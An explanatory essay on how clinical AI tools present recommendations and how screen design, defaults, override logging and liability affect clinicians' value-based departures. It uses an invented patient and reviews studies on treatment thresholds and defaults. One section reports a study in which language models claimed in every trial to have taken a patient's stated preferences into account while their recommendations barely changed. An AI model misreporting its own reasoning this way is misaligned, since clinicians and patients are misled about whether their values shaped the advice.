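# Designing clinical AI tools that leave clinicians free to depart from recommendations for good, value-based reasons

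## How clinical AI tools put recommendations in front of clinicians

Clinical AI tools are programs that use a patient's images, records or speech to make recommendations to a doctor, nurse or other clinician. A *recommendation* is any finding, action or wording that the tool proposes for the clinician to accept. When the clinician decides differently, that is an *override*, or departure. Clinicians sometimes override because they think the recommendation is factually wrong, and sometimes because the patient wants something else or will not accept the risk, even though they think the facts are right. Few people would deny clinicians the right to override for either reason, but how difficult or risky it is for them depends on the layout of screens as well as on hospital management and the law.

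Three kinds of tool matter most for that question. Imaging tools mark what looks abnormal on a scan or X-ray. Clinical decision support gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Ambient documentation software drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and the clinician then edits and signs it. An invented patient, Mrs. Doyle, will encounter all three over a couple of months.

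### The X-ray

Mrs. Doyle is 78. She has mild emphysema and looks after her husband, who has dementia. She has a chest X-ray because of a persistent cough, and by the time a radiologist opens the image, software has outlined two small spots, one in each lung. One such product, qXR-LN, appears in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It marks suspected lung nodules between 6 and 30 mm across in adults. A nodule is a small rounded patch of denser tissue, usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer.

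Radiologists may see the software's output in several places. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft of British guidance, calls for marks on the image that the viewer can switch on and off, and for text labels, such as "fracture" or "lung nodule", that radiologists can use to sort the queue of unread studies. It also calls for each algorithm's sensitivity and specificity to be declared (roughly, how rarely it misses a real abnormality and how rarely it raises a false alarm). The College wants the analysis finished before the radiologist begins, so in a department that follows the draft, the software draws the two outlines before anyone has formed an opinion about Mrs. Doyle's lungs.

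IHE, an international body that writes technical profiles so that equipment from different makers can work together, revised its profile for assessing AI findings in June 2025. The assessor, usually the radiologist, accepts each finding, accepts it with changes, or rejects it. She can also add a finding that the software missed, or record that she could not assess one. Accepted findings can go into the written report and travel with the images to other clinicians. The image archive hides rejected findings from ordinary view, though staff with special access can still retrieve them. Her rejections stay in a separate status record that names the person responsible for the assessment, and the hospital can use that record to track how often the software errs. IHE considered grading rejections by severity but has so far left the grades out.

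Mrs. Doyle's radiologist accepts the outline in the left lung, which surrounds a 9 mm nodule. She rejects the one on the right because it looks to her like a rib crossing a blood vessel, and the same shape appears on a film from six years earlier.

### The treatment recommendation

A CT scan confirms Mrs. Doyle's nodule, and a biopsy shows early lung cancer. When her lung specialist opens her record, a panel appears at the side of the screen. It recommends surgery to remove part of the lung, with the box already ticked, and offers radiotherapy as the alternative.

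Panels like this often follow a published format. HL7, a standards organisation for health data, maintains CDS Hooks (CDS stands for clinical decision support), a specification for how outside programs send these panels, which it calls cards, to a hospital's record system. Every card has a summary of under 140 characters and one of three urgency levels. It may also include suggestions, which HL7 advises record systems to show as buttons. If there are several, the sender can flag one as recommended, and the record system may then highlight or preselect it. A preselected suggestion is a *default*, meaning the option that takes effect, or is already selected, if the clinician does nothing. HL7 also allows about the strongest default possible, in which the record system applies actions without showing anyone a card.

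Accepting a suggestion takes a click or two and carries out every action in it, because HL7 treats those actions as a package. If "Refer for surgery" also includes orders for lung function tests and a heart scan, accepting it makes the referral and places both orders. If the specialist wants only the lung function tests, she has to accept the package and undo the rest, or reject the card and order the tests by hand.

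But Mrs. Doyle wants neither treatment for now. Surgery would put her in hospital while someone else looked after her husband, and it might leave her too short of breath to lift him. She would rather have another scan in three months and decide then, and she understands that the cancer may grow in the meantime. The card has no button for ordering a later scan. When the specialist dismisses it, a list of *override reasons* appears. These are explanations that a clinician can pick or type when declining a recommendation. HL7 advises record systems to show such a list if the sender supplies one, and gives "Patient refused" and "Contraindicated" as examples. A record system may also add a box for free text, or let the clinician dismiss the card without giving a reason. The specialist picks a reason, types a line about the husband, and orders the scan on another screen.

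These extra steps are *friction*, meaning the time, clicks, typing or explanation that an interface requires before an action goes through. Friction and defaults tend to work together. In *The Imbalanced User-AI Relationships as an Ethical Failure of Front-End Design*, Mwadime (2026) describes a design similar to Mrs. Doyle's card. A medication recommendation appears in bold at the top of the screen with the prescription already ticked, and the clinician must untick it to do anything else. Mwadime objects that this design makes disagreement an exception to the normal course.

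US law also treats the card and the X-ray software differently. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind manufacturers, classifies software that analyses medical images as a medical device subject to the agency's oversight. Decision support can fall outside the device rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information such as test results and guidelines, must support the clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and must let the clinician independently review the basis of the recommendation.

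A list of options meets the third condition more easily than a single directive does. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. That exception is hard to apply to a patient like Mrs. Doyle, because what counts as appropriate for her depends partly on what she wants. Software can take some account of a patient's preferences. One of the FDA's examples is a treatment planner for cognitive impairment that uses them along with age, sex and other illnesses. The card on the specialist's screen was based only on the tumour, the test results and Mrs. Doyle's age.

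### The note

An ambient tool has been running throughout the consultation. A minute after Mrs. Doyle leaves, the specialist sees a complete draft with a button to sign it. The draft gives the correct diagnosis and stage. On treatment, it reads: "Surgery discussed. Patient declined. Repeat CT in three months."

Here the tool recommends wording, and the specialist accepts it by signing. The draft then becomes part of the medical record under her name. To depart from it, she has to notice that something is missing and then edit the text. Every sentence in this draft is true, but it leaves out the husband, the lifting and the fact that Mrs. Doyle understood the risk. Without those details, the next reader can't tell that her refusal was a considered choice. The tool gives the specialist nothing to dismiss and no list of reasons to choose from, and the draft stands unless she takes time to edit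 it while the next patient waits.

Clinicians remain responsible for this kind of text. The Royal College of Radiologists takes this position on radiology reports written by language models, which radiologists must verify for accuracy and context. Mrs. Doyle's note is accurate but no longer includes the context.

### Wrong about the facts, or wrong for the patient

The radiologist's rejection of the right-hand outline is a *factual disagreement*. The software marked a nodule where she believes there is none, and a later scan could show whether she was right.

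The specialist's dismissal of the surgery card is a *value-based departure*. She accepts the diagnosis and the stage, and agrees that surgery offers the best chance of a cure. She dismisses the card because Mrs. Doyle puts her breathing and her husband ahead of that chance. No scan can settle whether Mrs. Doyle's priorities are right. A departure is justified if it rests on reasons a competent colleague could accept, whatever happens later, so the growth of the tumour would not by itself show that the specialist was wrong.

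Records do not always show whether a clinician dismissed a recommendation because the diagnosis was mistaken or dismissed a sound one because the patient did not want the treatment. In the HL7 format, both dismissals get the outcome value "overridden", and the reason that would distinguish them is optional. IHE's imaging profile does better because it separates a finding's correctness from its relevance. A radiologist can accept a finding as real and then mark it as clinically relevant or as relevant only for quality analysis, using criteria that IHE leaves to users. If she instead rejects a real finding because it makes no difference to the patient, the hospital's statistics will count it as a software error.

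*Automation bias* makes both sorts of override less likely. It is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to search less carefully, when one's own judgement would have been better. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted her to. Mrs. Doyle's radiologist would have made an error of commission if she had reported the rib as a nodule because it was outlined, and an error of omission if she had passed over a third spot because it wasn't. The agency says the bias is stronger when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information.

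Value-based departures fit this scheme less well. A test of the software's accuracy would not flag the surgery card as incorrect advice, but a specialist who followed it without asking about life at home would still have served Mrs. Doyle badly. The specialist's failure would look more like an omission, since she didn't ask the question because the card didn't prompt it.

### Where a penalty can fall

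Clinicians usually have the formal authority to override a tool's recommendation. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of how radiologists work with these tools, holds that the radiologist must keep the final power to confirm or override a prediction in light of the clinical context. But a clinician who is allowed to override may still worry about how long it will take in a full clinic, who will see it afterwards, or what they will make of it. Any of these worries is a reason to accept the recommendation that has nothing to do with the patient. Mwadime makes a similar complaint about a chat-based telemedicine service, calling its oversight "nominal rather than substantive" because clinicians can technically override the software's suggestions but get no help in questioning them during the consultation.

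The penalty can fall in four places.

1. **Effort at the screen.** This cost is immediate, and the clinician pays it whether or not anyone ever looks at the decision. Mrs. Doyle's specialist could have accepted surgery almost at once. Declining took her through a dismissal, a list of reasons, a typed comment, a separate order and an edit to the note. None of that is much on its own, but she sees patients all day.

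2. **The performance record.** *Override data* are records of who followed or departed from a tool's recommendations, including logs and metadata. From them a hospital can work out a clinician's *agreement rate*, the share of recommendations that she accepts. The standards bodies had other uses in mind: HL7 wants feedback so that the makers of decision support can improve it, and IHE wants to monitor the software. The data would serve for monitoring clinicians too. An HL7 feedback message gives the card, the outcome and the time. It has no field for the clinician's name, but in HL7's example of a clinician opening a patient's record, the request that produced the card includes an identifier for the user. A clinician who simply ignores a card generates no message, so the specialist who openly declines leaves more of a trail than a colleague who looks away.

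3. **Employment.** A manager who has agreement rates can bring them into appraisals, pay, the renewal of contracts or discipline, a prospect that legislators took up in bills in 2025 and 2026. The specialist does not need to have seen this happen to anyone. It is enough that she thinks it might, and that she does not know whether the person reading the figures can tell a value-based departure from carelessness.

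4. **Legal liability.** Suppose the cancer spreads before the three months are up and the family sues. Their lawyer may obtain a record, accurate to the second, that the software recommended surgery and the specialist dismissed it, together with a signed note that gives no reason beyond the patient's refusal. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, count the medicolegal side of storing AI results among the emerging problems for their specialty. Nor does agreeing with the software buy safety, at least for British radiologists: the Royal College of Radiologists holds them responsible for the interpretation of an image whether or not they used AI.

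## When a departure on value grounds is justified

A tool can have every fact about a patient right and still recommend the wrong treatment for her. A recommendation combines a prediction with a judgement about which harms are worth risking for which benefits, and patients differ in that judgement. For about half a century, medicine has had a simple formula that shows where the judgement enters a treatment decision.

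### The value judgement inside a recommendation

Two men come to an emergency department with chest pain. Each has a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung. The scanner won't be free until morning, so the doctor has to decide whether to start blood thinners overnight. The drugs keep a clot from growing, but they can cause serious bleeding whether or not there is a clot.

Call the probability of disease p. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease: how much better off he is with the drug than without it, after allowing for the bleeding risk. Let H be the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease, which here is the risk of bleeding for nothing. On average, treatment does more good than harm when

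p × B > (1 − p) × H

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > H − pH. Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, and dividing by H + B leaves the *treatment threshold*:

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose that for the first man H is 1 and B is 9. His threshold is 1/10, or 10%, so at a 20% risk he should have the drug. His expected benefit is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and his expected harm is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. For the second man H is 3 and B is 7, so his threshold is 30%. The same 20% risk is below that threshold. His expected benefit is 1.4 and his expected harm is 2.4, so he does better to wait for the scan.

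The two men are medically alike. Both had a stomach bleed ten years ago and run the same risk of another. The first hardly thinks about his, but the second remembers it as the worst week of his life and would accept a somewhat greater chance of dying from a clot to avoid a repeat. His dread adds 2 to H and subtracts 2 from B, because he would face the bleeding risk whether or not he developed a clot.

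A tool that recommends blood thinners whenever the risk exceeds 15% would recommend them for both men. Whoever chose 15% was in effect deciding that leaving a clot untreated is nearly six times as bad as treating a man who has none (85 divided by 15). The recommendation can be wrong for the second man even if the 20% estimate is accurate. H and B depend partly on facts that a doctor can get wrong, such as how often the drugs cause bleeding, and partly on how bad a bleed would be, which is for the patient to judge.

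*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends the method to cases where the doctor can also order a test. She withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above an upper one, and otherwise tests and acts on the result. Since both thresholds depend on the benefits and risks of treatment, patients with different priorities may also differ over whether a test is worth having.

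Mrs. Doyle's biopsy has settled the diagnosis, so *The threshold model revisited* offers a version of the formula that suits her better. When a bad outcome is part of what defines a disease, the classic formula counts that outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the benefit of treatment. The revised formula takes the diagnosis as certain and is used to find how likely the bad outcome must be before treatment is worth its harms. For Mrs. Doyle, that means estimating how likely a three-month delay is to do her serious damage, and weighing that risk against her breathing and her husband's care.

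Developers can also build in a value judgement before anyone sets a threshold, when they choose what counts as success. Amer, Gittins and colleagues (2025), in *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, point out that opioid treatment services disagree about this. Some define a good outcome as a patient who stops using drugs and leaves the programme, while others define it as one who stays on medication long term and uses fewer illicit drugs. A model trained on the first definition would score many of the second group's successes as failures, however accurate its predictions were.

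### McDougall and the ranked list

If a recommendation has to contain somebody's values, the patient's are the obvious choice. Rosalind McDougall (2019) defended a version of this view in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, part of an exchange about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. She saw both risks and opportunities in such systems for shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient decide together.

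Watson sorted treatments into green, amber and red groups (recommended, worth considering, not recommended) and ranked them by disease-free survival. A patient who would give up some months of life for fewer side effects got the same ranking as one who wouldn't. McDougall objected to this, and also because the list hid the value judgement behind it, so doctor and patient might take it for the right answer. She thought it wasn't enough for the doctor to bring in the patient's wishes afterwards, because by then the patient is only reacting to a ranking built on someone else's priorities. A system that gave a single recommendation would have worried her more, and Mrs. Doyle's card, with surgery already ticked, comes close to doing that.

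Her remedy was "value-flexible" AI, in which each patient's goals drive the ranking. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) relate this to value-sensitive design, an established method for taking account of human values when building technology. They also suggest testing it by measuring *value-congruence*, or how well the treatments patients choose match what they say matters to them. This measure comes from research on decision aids, which help patients compare their options.

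Early studies of Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, discuss two of them, in which agreement ranged from 76% for breast cancer in one study to 97.9% for metastatic lung cancer in the other. A case counted as agreement if the doctors' choice was in Watson's green or amber group. A system could score very well on this measure and still recommend treatments that don't fit the patient's values, since the doctors might have overlooked the patient's wishes too.

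Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall had misjudged the threat. He argued that Watson advises while the oncologist and patient still decide, and that if it is wrong to pressure patients by ranking their options, it was also wrong when doctors did it without computers. He added that machine learning is particularly good at handling differences between people, and better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of a patient's wishes.

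Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decision is sound in principle but hard to maintain in a clinic. He and his colleagues later observed that Watson supports the decision partly by producing the ranked list on its own. Its influence on the decision can therefore range from very little to full control. Where a hospital falls on that range depends on things like whether boxes are preselected and how much work it takes to untick them. If an oncologist has six minutes left and surgery is already selected, she has formally received only advice, but she and her patient are probably not making the decision unaided.

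### What a clinician owes when she disagrees

Even if the patient's values should prevail, a clinician who rejects a good recommendation on a whim can't justify it as respect for the patient. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) examine what is required of her in diagnosis. They use three breast cancer patients to distinguish kinds of conflict between doctor and software. With the first patient, the doctor has copied down the wrong treatment history, which they call a mistake. With the second, the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman who has no complaints, which they call a malfunction. In both cases, the right response is to follow whichever of the two, doctor or software, has made no error.

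The third patient's case is harder. The doctor sees no cancer and the software flags an early one, but neither has made an obvious error, and the doctor can see how the software could have reached its result. This is a *meaningful disagreement*. It is possible only if the doctor can make sense of the evidence behind the software's conclusion, because otherwise she knows only that the conclusion differs from hers and has no evidence to dispute.

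Kempt and colleagues want the clinician to keep the final decision, including the "prerogative to be wrong". They argue that only she can take responsibility, so only she should be able to settle a disagreement with the software. But if the software's diagnosis is reasonable, she must have reasons for rejecting it, just as she would need reasons to reject a second opinion from another doctor. They base this duty on her moral responsibility to the patient and deny that the software has any special authority over her.

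They also warn that if doctors have to prove the machine wrong every time they disagree, some will stop proposing diagnoses of rare diseases, and others will wait for the machine's answer and agree with it. Doctors therefore have a duty to have reasons for departing from a recommendation, but not to prove that it was mistaken. This difference matters for Mrs. Doyle's specialist, who has a good reason for dismissing the card but could never prove it wrong, because it is right on the medical facts.

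This account needs some adjustment to apply to values. Kempt and colleagues exclude questions of taste from meaningful disagreement because, they argue, purely personal reasons can't be debated. Mrs. Doyle's priorities may also be purely personal, but a colleague can examine the specialist's reasoning without sharing them. He can ask whether the priorities really are hers, whether she understood what she was turning down, and whether surgery would interfere with lifting her husband. All of these questions can be debated, and the last is close to an ordinary medical question.

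In a separate paper, Kempt and Nagel proposed a more formal remedy, the "rule of disagreement", which requires a second doctor's opinion when an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the first doctor's initial diagnosis. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that the rule would work for treatment. Their example is a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imagined system recommends full-dose blood thinners. The doctor prefers close monitoring because the patient is stable and because he fears another bleed after bad experiences with the drugs. Waiting for a second doctor could do harm if the clot needs prompt treatment, and the second doctor might propose a third plan.

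Pozzi and colleagues would first find out what the disagreement is about. The doctor may have evidence the system lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, or she may give the same evidence different weight, or she may be weighing different values. They also point out that a disagreement can end in an option that neither the doctor nor the system first proposed, such as a short course of the drug. When the departure is based on values, the patient is usually a better source than a second doctor, who can check the facts and the risks but has no special knowledge of how much the patient dreads a bleed.

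### Three conditions

These arguments point to three conditions for a justified value-based departure. First, an informed patient, or her proxy, wants something other than the tool's recommendation. Second, the reason is relevant to the choice. Third, the clinician's alternative falls within the standard of care, meaning the range of treatment that competent clinicians in the field would accept.

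Mrs. Doyle meets the first condition because she knows that surgery offers the best chance of a cure and that the cancer may grow while she waits. If her specialist had kept quiet about the surgery to spare her a hard decision, her wish to wait would count for much less. When a patient can't decide, the proxy's job is to report what the patient would want. If Mr. Doyle's dementia worsens and a tool recommends a feeding tube, his doctor should ask Mrs. Doyle what he would have said about it. The doctor should also help with her own exhaustion, but it isn't evidence of what he would want.

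A relevant reason connects something the patient cares about to a difference between the options. For example, surgery might leave Mrs. Doyle too breathless to lift her husband, and a scan wouldn't. The reason can be relevant even if it wouldn't persuade the doctor or most other patients. An override reason like "Patient refused" isn't enough by itself, because it records the decision but not why the patient made it. A patient is free to refuse surgery without explaining herself, and her doctor must respect that. The doctor should still ask why, and should record having asked even if the patient would rather not say.

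The standard of care limits what patients can request more than what they can refuse. A clinician who declines the tool's recommendation must still be able to defend the alternative medically. In the case Pozzi and colleagues describe, clinical guidelines give no definite answer for small clots, so other competent doctors might also choose monitoring. If Mrs. Doyle asked for high-dose vitamins to cure her lung cancer, her specialist would still have to respect her refusal of surgery, but shouldn't prescribe the vitamins as a treatment.

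The first two conditions ought to apply to accepting a recommendation as well as departing from one, even though nobody asks a clinician to fill in a box when she accepts. It might seem unfair to ask all this only of clinicians who depart. Pozzi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rule of disagreement, which requires an explanation only when doctor and machine differ, although both can be wrong together.

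### When the values belong to the clinician

The conditions are easy to apply to Mrs. Doyle's case because her specialist listened to her. Another lung specialist, Dr. Hale, has watched several patients in their eighties die slowly after chest surgery, and privately thinks operating at that age is usually cruel. His patient Mr. Brandt is 81 and has an early cancer much like Mrs. Doyle's, and the software recommends surgery. Dr. Hale tells him, "Most people your age wouldn't want to go through that." Mr. Brandt nods. Dr. Hale dismisses the card and writes, "Patient prefers monitoring."

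This departure fails the first condition because nobody told Mr. Brandt his chance of a cure or asked what he hoped to do with the next five years. On paper it looks as good as Mrs. Doyle's, because the note gives a preference that bears on the choice, and some competent colleagues might well choose monitoring for a man of 81. But Dr. Hale supplied the values, and Mr. Brandt's nod made them look like the patient's. McDougall's criticism of Watson, that its values were fixed and hidden, applies equally to Dr. Hale. The card did some good here, because without it there would be no sign that anyone had ruled out surgery.

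Now suppose Dr. Hale explains the options fairly and Mr. Brandt asks, "What would you do, doctor?" Dr. Hale says that he would avoid the operation because of what he has seen, adds that many surgeons would disagree, and asks whether that fits with how Mr. Brandt sees things. If Mr. Brandt then chooses monitoring, the departure is justified, because a patient may rely on his doctor's judgement if he knows that he is doing so. The departure would not be justified if Dr. Hale had presented his own view as what the evidence showed.

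The clinician may not know which of these he is doing. Dr. Hale probably believes that he is sparing old people suffering they wouldn't want. A longer list of override reasons wouldn't reveal the problem, since he would pick "patient preference" in good faith. The patient's own words are better evidence, especially a detail that the doctor is unlikely to have invented, like the lifting in Mrs. Doyle's case. Asking Mr. Brandt afterwards would be better still. Debrabander and Mertes propose a value-congruence test for software, and someone else could apply it to Dr. Hale by asking his patients what matters to them and comparing their answers with the treatment they got. If nearly all his older patients are recorded as preferring monitoring while his colleagues' patients are divided, someone should look into it, though that pattern wouldn't prove that he had misled any particular patient.

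### What language models do with a stated preference

McDougall's value-flexible system was mostly an aspiration in 2019. Language models make it look much more feasible, because a clinician can type in what the patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, March 2026) measured whether the recommendation changes in response.

Basu derived 22 short case descriptions from 98,759 anonymised notes from the care of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. He tested two of them, one about a cancer patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. He gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 13 versions of each case, for a total of 104 trials. One version stated no preference, and the other 12 each added a sentence from the patient. These sentences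 covered six subjects, including risk, cost and quality of life, with one sentence at each extreme of each subject.

The models rated how aggressive their own recommendation was from 1 to 5, and also reported whether they had acknowledged the patient's values. They said yes in every trial that contained a preference. Yet the aggressiveness score moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, which is four points. (The paper also gives this as 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

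| Model | Score with no preference stated | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

The 100% figure means less than it seems to, because Basu's instructions told the models to work any stated preferences into their reasoning and then asked them to tick a box saying whether they had. But it does show that a clinician can't rely on a model's statement that it considered a patient's preferences. The model may write "taking into account your patient's wish to avoid side effects" and then give much the same recommendation it would have given anyway.

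The small shifts are harder to interpret. A patient with chest pain needs a proper examination whether or not he is worried about cost, so a four-point swing would usually be alarming. A model that starts at 2 can also move down by only one point. The last column of the table is more troubling. It covers eight preferences for which Basu had specified in advance which way the recommendation should move, and three of the four models failed to move that way on at least two of them. The starting scores also matter, because when no one states a preference, how aggressive the recommendation is depends on the model, and few doctors know which model their hospital has bought.

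One of the 12 sentences, "I need a simple plan due to work and caregiving constraints," is close to what Mrs. Doyle might say. Basu left it out of the direction count because it concerns how complicated a treatment is more than how aggressive it is. So the study provides little evidence about the kind of preference that led to the departure in her case.

Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to do better on the heart case. Having the model score each option against several criteria, or state its default leanings first, raised the number of correct shifts from four of eight to five. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering made the recommendation slightly less responsive. None of the differences was statistically significant. This was a small pilot, with two cases, a single run of each trial and scores that the models gave themselves. Basu plans a larger one in which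 clinicians will judge the recommendations.

### Would better models remove the need to depart?

One could accept all of this and still think the problem is temporary because AI is improving quickly. DeepSeek-R1 moved the right way every time in Basu's test, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. A future system might listen to the whole consultation, hear about Mr. Doyle and the lifting, and recommend a scan in three months, which the specialist would accept with one click. Di Nucci expected machine learning to be good at this, and nothing in principle rules that out. If he is right, value-based departures will become rarer, which would be good for patients and greatly reduce clinicians' typing.

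Better software would not eliminate justified departures, because people often work out what they want only when they see the options. A patient may arrive willing to have surgery, then change her mind when she hears how long she would be in hospital. A recommendation that was right for her when she arrived can be wrong minutes later. Software could update it after she speaks, but until then the clinician has to be free to set it aside.

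Di Nucci acknowledged that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. If a card recommends monitoring for an 81-year-old, his doctor needs to know whether this is because surgery is too dangerous or because the software predicted from his age that he wouldn't want it. If it is only a prediction about his wishes, she may need to depart from the recommendation and offer surgery. A tool could avoid some of this problem by showing the predicted risks separately from the weights it gives them, and by letting her change the weights with the patient present.

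Even a correct prediction of a patient's choice does not replace letting her make it. Suppose software correctly predicts that Mrs. Doyle will decline surgery, and the recommendation card never mentions it. She gets the scan she would have chosen, but nobody has told her that surgery offered the best chance of a cure, and she has had no opportunity to accept it.

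## Highlighted and preselected recommendations

When Mrs. Doyle's specialist opened her record, surgery was already ticked. Unticking the box takes about a second, but defaults can have large effects even on decisions that matter a lot to people. When US employers began enrolling new staff in retirement plans automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%, a 2001 result cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a paper on designing choices for AI agents. Defaults in medical records also work, though how well they work varies a lot.

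### How a tick changes a decision

Mwadime's example is a prescription that goes ahead unless the clinician unticks it. Ticking the box in advance has several effects, and a designer who removes one of them may leave the others.

The obvious effect of preselecting a recommendation is to save effort. Accepting Mwadime's prescription takes no work, while declining it takes one click. The difference was greater for Mrs. Doyle's specialist, who needed several more steps to decline. A quicker screen would remove most of that difference.

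It would not change where the clinician looks. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 25 doctors in specialist training four real cases of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three of the cases came with some kind of AI display. One patient, a man in his seventies, had probably taken on too much fluid, and all the displays for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The numbers are small, but mentioning a plan seems to have been enough to get doctors to consider it, whatever else the display said about it. Mrs. Doyle's card mentioned surgery and radiotherapy but not a later scan.

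People also take a preselected option as advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed how much the wording of advice can matter even when following it takes the same effort. They asked 438 clinicians to read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some clinicians got advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men. When the advice read "our model thinks you should call for police help," clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, neither gap appeared. A preselected option is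 probably closer to telling clinicians what to do than to flagging a risk.

Finally, a default makes departing from it feel like an exception, which is Mwadime's main objection. Some of the sepsis displays showed what other clinicians had done for similar patients. One doctor was about to stop fluids and give diuretics, noticed that "pretty much nobody did that," and looked for another way to deal with the fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues saw doctors back away from a plan for this reason in four cases. A preselected tick doesn't show what other clinicians did, but it suggests that the hospital expects most people to leave it in place.

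### Defaults in medical records

Most of the older evidence comes from studies of opioid prescribing. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) randomised 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx, covering 21,331 patients. At half of the sites, new opioid prescriptions came prefilled with 10 tablets, where the field had usually been set to 30 or left blank. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more at these sites than at the others, and the average prescription shrank by about two tablets more. Doctors at the sites with the new default still prescribed more than 10 tablets 46% of the time.

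Removing a default can also change what clinicians prescribe. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, report that the average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4, and the median from 20 to 12, after a Memphis emergency department deleted a preset quantity of 20 tablets. The data are from 2017 and 2018. The study had no control group, and concern about opioids was rising across the country, so the deletion may not explain the whole decline.

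The change also varied by role. Senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, while surgical residents hardly changed theirs. Lord and colleagues doubt that the residents' patients needed 20 tablets, because the senior surgeons were treating similar people. They suspect the residents had absorbed the old default. If so, a hospital can't undo a default's influence just by deleting it.

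*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial of default palliative care referrals at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm identified patients with advanced cancer who might benefit from palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress and can run alongside cancer treatment. At seven clinics, the patient's clinician got a message proposing a referral. Unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours and gave a reason, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment. Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients at those clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at the others. Clinicians opted out for about 10% of patients.

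Defaults influence clinicians' choices reliably enough that researchers now use them to run trials. *Addressing 'hard-to-fund' research questions in bowel research* (Chapman, Bisset and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which the record system randomly varies which treatment is listed first or preselected. Clinicians can still choose freely, and the researchers compare outcomes between the groups. One trial removes the painkiller gabapentin from the standard order set for some patients having breast surgery. With over 450 patients enrolled, its "nudge strength" was above 80%, meaning roughly that clinicians seldom overrode the assignment.

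Prompts that still require the clinician to act have a poorer record. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, examined why a New York trial had failed. The hospital system wanted doctors to cut back on diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 and over, for whom low blood sugar can be more dangerous than high. It added alerts and put the preferred drugs at the top of a list, but prescribing did not measurably change over 18 months. Clinicians left 764 comments on the alerts. In 308 they disagreed with the guideline, in 203 they complained that the alert came at the wrong time or to the wrong person, and in 69 they cited the patient's preferences.

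These studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but roughly, the effects were largest when a default took effect without the clinician doing anything, as with the Tennessee referrals and the missing gabapentin. Prefilling a number in an order the doctor was already writing had a modest effect. Asking doctors to stop a treatment they believed in had almost no effect.

### What carries over to AI recommendations

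These effects probably run in the same direction with clinical AI tools. If a hospital lets software place orders that stand unless someone cancels them, as HL7's format permits, it should expect few cancellations, whether a fixed rule or a language model chose the orders.

The effects may differ in size for AI recommendations. At the Bronx sites with the new default, every new opioid prescription started at 10 tablets, and any doctor could see that the number wasn't based on her patient. An AI recommendation is supposed to be, which could make it more persuasive or give the doctor more to argue with. In an earlier sepsis study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians were shown recommendations from a real model, with nothing preselected. Their treatment matched the model's about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33%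 when they didn't. The researchers had picked cases where the model departed from usual practice, so this was a hard test of its influence. Even so, an experienced clinician with her own view won't necessarily follow a recommendation just because she sees it.

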